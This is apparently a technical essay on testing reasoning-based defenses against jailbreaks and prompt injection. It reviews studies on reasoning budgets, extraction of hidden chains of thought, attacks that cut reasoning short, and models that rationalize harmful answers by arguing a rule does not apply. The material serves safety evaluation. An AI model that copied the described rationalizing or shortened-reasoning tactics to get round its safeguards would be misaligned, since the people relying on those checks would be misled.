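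How much of a model's reasoning users can see changes between versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to the Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Testers of one Claude model may therefore assume an attacker who sees more or less of the reasoning than users of the next model do.

### Applying the two conditions to a reasoning defense

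The table shows who has each part of a reasoning-based defense under each of the three kinds of release, and whether keeping that part secret would be acceptable.

| Part | Open weights | Interface that shows reasoning | Interface that hides or summarizes it | Easy to replace? | Safe from extraction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Everyone, if published; otherwise partly visible in the reasoning | Everyone, if published; otherwise partly visible in the reasoning | Everyone, if published; otherwise the provider | No | No |
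| Training method | Everyone, if published | Everyone, if published | Everyone, if published | No | Not reliably |
| Chain of thought | Everyone | All users | The provider; users may get a summary | No | No |
| Reasoning budget | Everyone, with full control | Users, who choose a level | Users, who choose a level | Yes | No |
| Weights | Everyone | The provider, unless it publishes them | The provider | No | Exact weights mostly; imitations no |

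OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so an attacker can read most of the rules. A developer that kept its rules private would gain little, because an attacker can work out roughly what they forbid by noting which requests the model refuses. Deliberative alignment trains the rules into the model, so replacing them means training again, and the new rules would have to forbid mostly the same things.

Published papers describe how deliberative alignment, STAR-1 and TARS work. A developer can keep its exact training data and reward model secret, but after a leak it could not switch to a different method without retraining. Withholding documentation does not fully protect the method either. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that a model's reasoning can reveal both its training techniques and how it decides to refuse.

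The chain of thought is the hardest case. An attacker only needs to know how the model tends to reason about a certain kind of request, and a few old examples show that. The exact text is hard to predict, since a model usually words its reasoning differently each time, but the attacker doesn't need it. The developer cannot change how the model tends to reason without more training, so the first condition fails.

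Recent studies suggest that the second one fails as well. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and the length of the recovered text closely matched the token counts the companies reported. They told the companies and afterwards could not repeat the attack. In September, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reported getting reasoning-like text out of several closed models, including GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 93.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems this way, compared with 97.5% using its hidden reasoning at high effort. The text could be a plausible story written for the reader and not the model's actual reasoning, but on open models, where Luo and colleagues could compare the two, much of the wording was the same.

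Summaries can also reveal a model's reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reconstructed detailed reasoning from only a model's answers and short summaries, and the reconstructions overlapped heavily with the real reasoning where the researchers could check. These studies show that a tester shouldn't assume the reasoning will stay hidden, but none of them measured whether recovering it makes jailbreaks easier.

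Attackers can often set the reasoning budget themselves, so it is hardly a secret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all let customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Customers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they can on DeepSeek V4 and, at most effort levels, on Claude Haiku 5.5. A business that builds a product on one of these models can fix the effort level for its users, but even then, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, the wording of a user's message can make Claude think more or less. OpenAI and Google also report how many reasoning tokens each response used, so an attacker can see how long the reasoning was even when its text is hidden. If a safety claim holds only at high effort, the developer has to state that and make sure attackers can't lower the effort.

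It is more reasonable to withhold the weights of a closed model. An attacker cannot normally work them out from the model's answers, although the provider could not replace them cheaply if they leaked. An attacker can still train an imitation of the model. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) found that exposed reasoning was about twice as useful for this as answers alone, and 96.7% as useful as the model's real internal reasoning. Attackers have used imitations of image classifiers to get around masked gradients, but it is less clear that an imitation of a very large reasoning model would be close enough for this.

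So none of the five parts fully meets both conditions. For a closed model, a developer can reasonably assume that the attacker lacks the weights, because this is a limit on access that the developer can state in the claim. The developer should still give its testers the rules, a description of the training, and the raw chain of thought, and let them use any reasoning level available to customers.

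### When a weaker attacker is a fair assumption

Some developers will think this too strict. Most people who attack a commercial model cannot compute its gradients. They have to pay for their messages, and the company can limit how many they send and ban suspicious accounts. A defense that fails against a white-box attacker with unlimited time might still stop nearly everyone who tries to misuse the model, and a developer with a limited budget has good reason to care about those people most. Carlini and colleagues partly agree. They say that a defense meant for security should model a realistic adversary, and that a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model needs a very different test from a self-driving car's vision system.

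A claim about a weaker attacker is legitimate if it states the attacker's limits, but it applies only while those limits hold. The old test no longer covers the defense if the developer publishes the weights, raises the message limit or starts to show the reasoning, or if an outsider finds a way around a limit. For example, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning that was supposed to be inaccessible, with only an ordinary customer's access.

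The effect of message limits is easy to overestimate. They restrict what the attacker sends to the target model, but not how long the attacker works elsewhere, for example on an open-weight model trained in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker will spend as much time as needed. A limit of 1,000 messages per account means little unless the developer also says how many accounts one person can open.

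Carlini and colleagues reject outright tests that assume the attacker doesn't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against someone that weak. They later regretted not making this explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper to support such tests. Query limits make an attack harder even for someone who knows the defense, whereas an attacker's ignorance stops protecting it once they read the paper describing it.

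### One claim, written twice

Suppose that an invented company, Larkfield, releases a model called Heron-2 with this announcement:

> Heron-2 reasons about our safety policy before it answers, which makes it highly robust to jailbreaks.

The sentence doesn't identify the attacker, the forbidden tasks or the success rate that "highly robust" allows. It also credits the reasoning without comparing Heron-2 to a model that lacks it. A version that others could test would be longer:

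> This claim covers the version of Heron-2 released on November 2, 2026, with Larkfield's separate content filters switched off. The attacker wants usable instructions for any of the 200 forbidden tasks in Larkfield's published test set. The attacker knows the safety rules and the training method, can read the chain of thought even though the interface hides it, and can choose any available reasoning level, but does not have the weights. For each task, the attacker can send up to 1,000 text messages across any number of accounts. This attacker will get usable instructions for at most 10 of the 200 tasks. An attacker with the same knowledge and limits can succeed on at least 60 against a copy of Heron-2 trained on the same requests and answers without the safety reasoning. The claim does not cover images or prompt injection, and it no longer applies if Larkfield publishes the weights.

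An outside team refutes the claim if it gets usable instructions for 11 tasks within these limits. An attack that needs 5,000 messages per task exceeds the limits and doesn't refute the claim, but Larkfield should still find out how many messages its customers can actually send.

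## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

The rewritten claim for Heron-2 lets the attacker choose any reasoning level, because a model may be easier to attack at one level than at another. A model's reasoning budget is how much reasoning a developer or user allows or requests, usually counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A bigger budget gives the model more room to notice an attack and recall the rule that applies, but it also gives the attacker more text to influence and, where the reasoning is visible, to read.

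### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. They varied how hard the attacker worked and how long the model reasoned, and measured the attack success rate for each combination. They lengthened the reasoning by asking the models for more effort, as they would on ordinary tasks. They did not train the models against the attacks and, except in tests with images, did not prompt them to spend the extra reasoning on defense.

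Varying both the length of the model's reasoning and the attacker's effort shows whether an attacker can cancel the benefit of longer reasoning by working a little harder. Effort meant something different for each attack, such as the length of the prompt, the number of tries, or the number of instructions planted on a web page.

Most of the tasks had clear rules. In the arithmetic tasks, the model had to solve a problem and ignore any text inside a marked span, which the attacker could fill. The attacker tried to make the model output 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Each problem had one right answer, so checking whether an attack worked required no judgment. In a browsing task, the model looked up a fact on a page that also contained planted instructions to output a particular word. Another set of tasks used unambiguous rules from OpenAI's model specification.

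The tasks are artificial because Zaremba and colleagues wanted to separate failures caused by vague rules from failures to apply clear rules correctly. They compare the rules to the law and the model to a judge. More time to think may make a judge more reliable, but it does not fix a badly written law.

On most of the clear tasks, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. A static attack that filled the prompt with examples of the wrong behavior worked more often with more examples. But at any fixed number of examples, longer reasoning eventually defeated it, for three kinds of mathematics problem and all three of the attacker's goals. In the browsing task, longer reasoning brought the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings.

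Attacks did not always succeed less often as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed when the model reasoned very little, succeeded more often as it reasoned more, and then failed again as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first reasoned too little to carry out the attacker's instruction. A tester who compared only two small amounts of reasoning could have concluded that more reasoning makes the model easier to attack.

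They also used adaptive attacks. In one, a second language model wrote attacks, got feedback on each failure and had up to 25 tries. Longer reasoning again went with fewer successful attacks on the clear tasks, but the way they plotted these results may exaggerate the benefit. They added up the defending model's reasoning over a whole series of tries, and a series ended at the first success. Series with early successes therefore had lower reasoning totals than long runs of failures, which would produce some of the same pattern even if longer reasoning gave no protection.

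In the strongest attack, a white-box attacker optimized the numbers that represent text inside the model, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Longer reasoning helped in nearly all tasks, but an attacker who could optimize enough of the input still succeeded often at every budget tested. The fall in attack success toward zero therefore applies to attackers of limited strength. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that these models can be broken and that stronger attacks may exist.

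### Forty human testers

In the experiment closest to real misuse, forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels, trying to make it violate OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit acts, extremism or self-harm. They did not know which level they were attacking, the order was random, and the testers rotated between batches so that no level was tested with only one style of attack.

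The testers attacked each level until they had 20 successes, and Zaremba and colleagues recorded how many attempts each success took. They then tried each successful attack on the other four levels, so every level faced 80 attacks that had worked on another level.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
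| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Between the lowest and highest levels, the mean number of attempts needed for a success roughly doubled, from 11.0 to 22.6, and the success rate of transferred attacks roughly halved, from 36% to 19%. The blinding and random order make this better evidence than most comparisons of this kind, but the samples are small, with only 20 successes behind each mean in the table. If every attempt at a given level has the same chance of working, a rough 95% interval for the increase in attempts is about 1 to 22. The corresponding interval for the drop in the transfer success rate is about 3 to 31 percentage points. The direction of both changes is therefore fairly certain, but the data cannot establish their size or separate the middle levels from each other.

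Another weakness of the transfer figures is that each level faced a different set of attacks. Level 1 faced attacks from levels 2 to 5, while level 5 faced attacks from levels 1 to 4. If attacks that beat a long-reasoning model tend to be better attacks, level 1 faced a harder set, and part of the drop comes from the attacks themselves.

Even at the highest level, a tester needed about 23 attempts on average to succeed. This would deter a casual user, but the success rate is still far above the near-zero rates in the arithmetic tasks, and an attacker with a few hundred messages would expect to succeed several times.

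### Misuse requests, and reasoning of unusual length

Zaremba and colleagues got mixed results with harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests and measured goodness@0.1, the average of the worst tenth of the safety scores for each request. This score rose almost steadily as the models reasoned longer. But when the attacking language model wrote new attacks for these requests, it succeeded within a few tries at every reasoning budget. Longer reasoning also did not seem to help against the example-filled prompts, which worked less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on a reworded version.

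They blame the grader more than the models. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent, which left a question that an honest person might ask. OpenAI's policies may allow answering such a question, but the automatic grader compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted it as a success for the attacker. Their published examples make this explanation believable. If they are right, though, the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning helps against misuse requests, which are what developers most want these defenses to stop.

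The explanation also depends on what the claim covers. An attacker who hides their purpose and gets useful instructions has what they wanted, even if the model followed its policy. Under a claim about usable instructions, such as Heron-2's, that would count as a successful attack.

Zaremba and colleagues also showed that an attacker can use the input to shorten the model's reasoning, which made attacks much more successful against o1-mini and somewhat more successful against o1-preview. A developer can watch for this because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. The researchers checked whether their other attacks also worked by shortening the reasoning, but most hardly changed its length and some increased it.

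At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on responses of medium length. In those longest responses, the models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. The extra length may not have caused the failures, since a confusing input could cause both. Still, a result for an average reasoning budget may not hold for every response, and an attacker will look for inputs where it doesn't.

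### Open models, with the reasoning hidden and visible

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning, and the researchers gave few details of how the effort setting lengthened it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on twelve open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These included several versions of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models, and two models trained on STAR-1.

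Budget forcing sets a model's reasoning budget directly. When the reasoning reaches the budget, a program ends it and makes the model answer. If the model would stop earlier, the program adds a word that prompts it to continue. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. This method gives much tighter control than an effort setting, but a model that is cut off or made to continue may not reason as it would have on its own.

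Wu and colleagues ran three tests:

1. For prompt injection, 500 prompts each contained a main task and some data with an unrelated instruction hidden in it. The model resisted if it ignored the hidden instruction.
2. For prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make a model reveal its confidential instructions, 570 prompts each contained a secret passcode. The model resisted if it did not give the passcode away.
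3. For harmful requests, the researchers sent 450 requests from 45 categories, and another language model judged whether the tested model refused.

When only the final answer was scored, longer reasoning helped in the first two tests. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its resistance to extraction rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests changed little. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every budget.

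The prompts probably explain much of the difference. In the injection and extraction tests, the prompts included explicit rules about which instructions to follow and which to disregard, so extra reasoning gave the model more chances to apply them. The harmful requests came with no such rules, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of these requests limited how much reasoning could help. The requests also contained no jailbreaks, so the flat result is weak evidence about whether a larger reasoning budget protects a model from disguised requests. The researchers also did not tailor any of their attacks to the models, so the gains are evidence about static attacks only.

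They then scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, as if the attacker could read it, and the trend reversed. In the injection test, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. In the extraction test, it fell by roughly 60 points. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points. QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen-14B are different models, so their figures can't be compared directly, but the averages over all twelve models show the same reversal.

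### Why more reasoning means more chances to leak

Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with a short argument about probability. Call a token harmful if it gives the attacker something they want, such as a secret passcode. Let p₁ be the chance that the first reasoning token is harmful, p₂ the chance that the second is harmful if the first was not, and so on. The chance that none of the first L tokens is harmful is then a product:

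chance of no harmful token = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_L)

Now suppose that the risk at each token is always at least some small number p. Each factor is then at most 1 − p, so the whole product is at most (1 − p)^L. The chance of at least one harmful token is whatever remains:

chance of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token in a chain of thought has a one in ten thousand risk of causing a leak (p = 0.0001), the bound on the risk for the whole chain is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000, 33% for 4,000 and 80% for 16,000.

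The argument requires that the risk per token never fall below p, however long the model has been reasoning. It doesn't require the tokens to be independent, because each token's risk is already conditional on the earlier tokens. The lower limit is doubtful, though, because once a model has recognized an attack and decided to refuse, its later tokens may be much safer than its earlier ones. If the risk starts at 0.0001 per token and halves after every 100 tokens, the chance of a leak never exceeds about 2%, however long the reasoning continues.

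A weaker version of the argument does not assume a minimum risk. Adding tokens to a text cannot remove a harmful one, so the chance of a leak cannot fall as the same reasoning gets longer. This applies well to budget forcing, where a long chain of thought is largely a continuation of a short one. It applies less well to an effort setting, because a model asked for high effort may reason differently from the first sentence on. The measured declines are therefore better evidence than the formula, which mainly shows how a tiny constant risk would add up.

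Wu and colleagues caution that whether a leak in the reasoning does harm depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally says or does, so the attack fails if the model works out an answer to the planted question but leaves it out of its reply. The fall from 90% to below 20% is therefore the largest of the declines but one of the less worrying ones. With a secret passcode, however, the attacker has it as soon as it appears in reasoning they can read. Reasoning about a harmful request might likewise contain dangerous instructions that the final answer omits.

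Hiding the reasoning prevents these leaks only while it stays hidden, and it does not help if the model can act while it reasons. Some models call outside tools, such as a search engine or an email program, during their chain of thought. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls while reasoning. When the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the resistance of Phi-4-reasoning to planted instructions that triggered unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. These models had no real tools and no training in using them this way, so the figure is only a first indication, but the mechanism is sound because a tool call can do damage even if nobody sees it.

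### When extra reasoning helps

Longer reasoning worked well in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others. One case where it mostly failed suggests a possible explanation. Zaremba and colleagues gave an o1 model with vision images that other researchers had altered to fool a different company's model. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that those attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and still 39% at the largest reasoning budget shown.

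McDonald, Fort and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation at answer time helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. A rule such as "ignore the text in this image" can protect a model only if the model can still follow instructions while processing the attacked input. A model that has learned to handle altered images can combine that skill with its ability to follow rules. Without that skill, the model bases its longer reasoning on a misreading of the image.

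The researchers tested this on three related vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. A white-box attacker searched for up to 100 steps for image changes that would make the model answer incorrectly. As a defense, the researchers added a security instruction to the prompt and repeated part of it up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed under two limits on how much each color value could change on the 0 to 255 scale.

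| Adversarial training | Limit of 16, no instruction | Limit of 16, five repeats | Limit of 64, no instruction | Limit of 64, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | Attack failed | Attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The model with heavy adversarial training gained by far the most from the repeated instruction, as the hypothesis predicts. McDonald and colleagues also point to the lightly trained model, which gained 8.4 steps at the smaller limit and only 2.5 at the larger one. But as percentages, those gains are 45% and 37%, which is a small difference. Repeating an instruction is also a crude substitute for reasoning.

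Other experiments come closer to real reasoning. When the three models reasoned before classifying 200 attacked images, accuracy rose by 6.5 points for the model with no adversarial training, 9.5 for the one with light training and 11 for the one with heavy training. Only the last two gains passed the researchers' test for statistical significance, but the gap between 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six images. Comparing these gains with those on clean versions of the same images is more informative. The model with no adversarial training gained 12.5 points on the clean images, so the attack removed about half of the benefit of reasoning. The other two models gained about as much on attacked images as on clean ones.

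Greater size did not make up for a lack of this kind of training. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a far larger model, improved only from 27.0% to 27.5% on attacked images. InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, which is trained to reason at length, gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until the researchers hardened its image-processing component. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* therefore recommends combining defenses built in during training with extra computation at answer time.

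All of this evidence concerns images and may not carry over unchanged to text jailbreaks, but it does fit the text results. Longer reasoning did best against attacks written in ordinary language that broke a clearly stated rule, and worse against inputs optimized to look unlike anything in the training data. If the hypothesis holds for text, tests with familiar jailbreaks will overstate the protection that a bigger reasoning budget gives, because an attacker who knows the defense will look for unfamiliar inputs.

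### Turning reasoning on and off in 2026

The o1 models are long out of date, and results from twelve open models of moderate size may not apply to the largest ones. Anthropic has published comparisons for newer models, but only for prompt injection. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts on each scenario. The browser test uses ten attempts per scenario, with attacks by professional testers.

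The figures below for Claude Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. The others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. For all of them, Anthropic had switched off the separate filters that check for injected instructions.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, reasoning on | Successful attempts, reasoning off | Scenarios broken, on and off |
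|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.15% | 7 and 4 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% | 27 and 29 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 23 and 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% | 36 and 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% | 40 and 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% | 4 and 7 of 14 |
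| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% | 1 and 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 7 and 9 of 14 |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 81 and 60 of 129 |

Attempts succeeded less often with reasoning on in five of the nine comparisons and more often in the other four. For Opus 4.8, reasoning more than halved the attack success rate in coding, but the rate was much higher with reasoning in the browser. For Sonnet 5, the direction changed with the attacker. It was slightly weaker with reasoning against the older coding attacker, though this rests on about 24 successes with reasoning compared with 12 without in 8,000 attempts. Against the stronger attacker, reasoning halved the success rate.

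Reasoning made each attempt less likely to work, but even that large gain gave little protection against a persistent attacker. With 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios when Sonnet 5 reasoned and in all 40 when it didn't.

In the older coding test, safety filters sent 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 instead, so the Opus 5 figures describe a mixture of the two models. The filters redirected no Sonnet 5 requests in that test.

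The July card also contained an error. Gray Swan later found that its runs labeled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used reasoning, because Anthropic had changed its interface to turn reasoning on by default and the test program had left the setting blank. In July, Opus 5 seemed to resist attacks in computer use equally well either way, with attack success rates of 0.54% with reasoning and 0.39% supposedly without. In the corrected September test, the rates were 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without. Other parts of the set-up had also changed, so the error may not account for the whole difference.

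The browser figures for Opus 4.8 also call for caution. Anthropic ran that test in Claude Cowork, and it says in the September card that nobody can turn reasoning off in that product. It is therefore unclear what the July run without reasoning measured. This was the most striking case in which reasoning appeared to make a model easier to attack, but reasoning may not have had that effect.

Customers can't turn off reasoning in some models, such as Fable 5.1. Outside testers therefore can't compare those models with and without reasoning, but they can still compare different effort levels.

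### What to vary and what to record

A test of a reasoning-based defense should cover the full range of reasoning budgets that an attacker could choose or cause, including no reasoning where the interface allows it. Two budgets are too few, because the attack success rate can rise and then fall as the budget grows. At each budget, the tester should vary the attacker's effort and search for new attacks, because reusing attacks from another budget only measures how well they transfer.

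The tasks matter as much as the budgets. Tasks with clear rules show whether the model applies a rule reliably, but they can't replace the misuse requests that a safety claim is usually about. Some of the attacks should be unlike anything the model was likely trained on.

For every attempt, the tester should record the reasoning budget requested and the number of reasoning tokens the model used. The two can differ because a setting did not take effect, as in the July card, or because the attack made the reasoning shorter or longer. For comparison, the tester also needs the reasoning length for the same request without the attack. The tester should keep the figures for each attempt, since an average can hide a few very short or very long chains of thought.

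To estimate the effect of a larger reasoning budget, testers should group results by the budget requested, which they control. Confusing inputs produce both long reasoning and failures, so grouping by the length used would mix the effect of reasoning with the difficulty of the input. The length used is useful for diagnosing failures afterwards.

Testers should also record which model answered, and score attack success separately for the final answer, any reasoning the attacker can read, and any actions the model took while reasoning. If they merge these into a single success rate, that rate could rise or fall with the reasoning budget depending only on what they chose to count.

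Suppose Heron-2 normally writes about 3,000 tokens of reasoning on Larkfield's forbidden tasks at its highest reasoning level, and an outside team gets usable instructions for 12 of the 200 tasks. If the reasoning in those 12 cases averaged 250 tokens, the team had found a way to cut short the reasoning that the defense depends on, and Larkfield could respond by requiring a minimum length or flagging short reasoning. If it averaged 3,000 tokens, the model had reasoned at its usual length and still reached a harmful answer, so Larkfield would need to find out where the reasoning went wrong.

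## Which step of the safety reasoning fails

To find the fault in Heron-2's reasoning, Larkfield can separately examine the four steps on which a reasoning-based defense depends:

1. Noticing: the model begins to consider safety.
2. Recall: it brings up the rule that covers the request.
3. Application: it judges the request correctly under that rule.
4. Follow-through: its answer matches its conclusion.

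An attacker only has to break one of them. Let n be the chance that the model notices, r the chance that it recalls the right rule once it has noticed, a the chance that it then applies the rule correctly, and f the chance that the answer follows. Then:

chance of a reasoned refusal = n × r × a × f

If each of these is 0.98, the model refuses about 92% of harmful requests in this way. If an attack lowers a to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the figure falls to 47%. The overall refusal rate may be higher because models sometimes refuse without any relevant reasoning. Testers should count those refusals separately.

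For every attempt, the tester should save the request, the raw chain of thought and the answer, and record the first step that failed.

| Step | What a failure looks like in the record | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The reasoning treats the request as an ordinary task | Whether any sentence raises safety, and how far into the reasoning it comes |
| Recall | The reasoning raises safety but cites no rule, or the wrong one | The rule cited, the rule that applies, and what happens when the tester supplies the right rule |
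| Application | The reasoning cites the right rule but argues that the request falls outside it | The conclusion, the reason for any exception, and a separate judge's ruling on the plain request |
| Follow-through | The reasoning concludes that the model should refuse, but the answer helps | Separate labels for the conclusion and the answer, and several answers generated from the same reasoning |

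### Noticing and recall

Evaluators can borrow labels for this kind of log from *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful chains of thought into 16 types. Some of the types closely fit the four steps. "Risk acknowledgement" is a sign of noticing, and "compliance check" means the model cites a rule. "Constraint reframing" is an application failure, in which the model redescribes the request so that the rule no longer seems to cover it.

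In 70% of the reasoning chains that produced harmful content, none of the five sentences just before that content raised safety or offered an excuse. This figure may overstate how often the models failed to notice a safety problem, because a safety remark six sentences earlier would not have counted. The four open models that wrote these chains also had little safety training, so the figure is weak evidence about models with a reasoning-based defense.

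A model may register a danger even if its chain of thought never mentions safety. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined a medical model's internal state as it read each request. Safety concerns appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. They also appeared for unsafe requests that the model answered, but in those cases no decision to refuse formed. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can register a danger without refusing the request.

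Testers can check recall by giving the model the rule. If it then refuses, it had probably failed to recall the rule, but if it still complies, the failure has another cause. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a version of this check on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment. They trained copies of it to follow a short constitution that included a rule against helping with serious harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for answering harmful requests written in one particular style. Showing the models the constitution again, or starting their reasoning with a reminder of it, still left the rate of harmful answers far above its earlier level, so forgetting the rule was not the main problem.

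### Application

The same experiment gives an example of application failure. In the models trained on a constitution, the reasoning before 92% of harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply. In one chain of thought, for example, the model dismissed a homemade blade as "just a small weapon". When Khursheed and colleagues gave the original gpt-oss-20b the same harmful reward but no constitution training, only 34% of harmful answers came after such an argument. The model often gave no justification and treated the request as a routine problem.

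By the end of training, both kinds of model answered harmful requests in that style about equally often. The constitution training had slowed the change and moved much of the visible failure from the noticing step to the application step. More discussion of safety in the record therefore doesn't show that a defense is working. A person using a jailbreak cannot retrain the model, so these percentages don't predict how often users would succeed. But the pattern can also arise without a hostile reward. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), which defines it as reasoning in which a model recognizes a request as harmful and then rationalizes helping anyway, found it in models trained only on harmless reasoning tasks.

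An evaluator has to distinguish rationalizing from honest disagreement about a vague rule. One way is to give several human judges the rule and a plain statement of the request, without the attacker's framing. If they agree that the rule forbids the request, the model misapplied the rule. If they disagree, the rule needs rewriting, and more training on it would not help much.

### Follow-through

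The first three checks rely on the written reasoning, so they are useful for diagnosis only if that reasoning affects the answer. A model could settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to match. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties that a tester can check:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
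- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning written to justify a decision already made can pass the sufficiency test because it points to the right answer, but it fails the necessity test.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses, using four open models and 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If some of a prompt's chains always lead to 0 and the rest always lead to 1, the scores vary between chains but not within them, so the choice of chain explains all the variation.

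Holding the reasoning chain constant substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence of the chain could decide the outcome by itself. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may have taught the smaller model to produce text that looks like deliberation but does not function as deliberation.

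*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reaches a more skeptical conclusion about four open models, again including gpt-oss-20b. A simple classifier used each model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95. Guessing would score 0.5. The first word of the reasoning predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state, not in the text.

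The outcome also rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. About 74% of the passages that seemed to weigh refusing against helping came after the outcome was almost fixed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

These two sets of results are compatible. Many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, and a model can classify them correctly before it reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the clearest effects on prompts where the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and an attacker will look for those prompts. Reasoning may therefore contribute little to a defense's performance on an ordinary benchmark but a good deal on borderline requests. Testers should report results for clear and borderline requests separately.

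Low variation also doesn't show that the answer follows the stated conclusion. A model that always reasons toward refusal and then always complies would show no variation. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a similar pattern inside several poorly aligned open models. They trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In the poorly aligned models, the estimate rose during the reasoning and stayed as high as in well-aligned models, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues disabled about 3% of the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, attack success fell below 10%, so these heads were probably suppressing refusals the models would otherwise have given.

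A test that removes the reasoning to see whether the answer changes needs a control, because the removal can also disrupt the format the model expects. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to step in, found that deleting the reasoning made the model step in almost every time. Much of this change came from the disrupted format. The content of the reasoning had a real but modest effect when compared with neutral filler text. A safety test should therefore compare the original reasoning with both no reasoning and filler of the same length.

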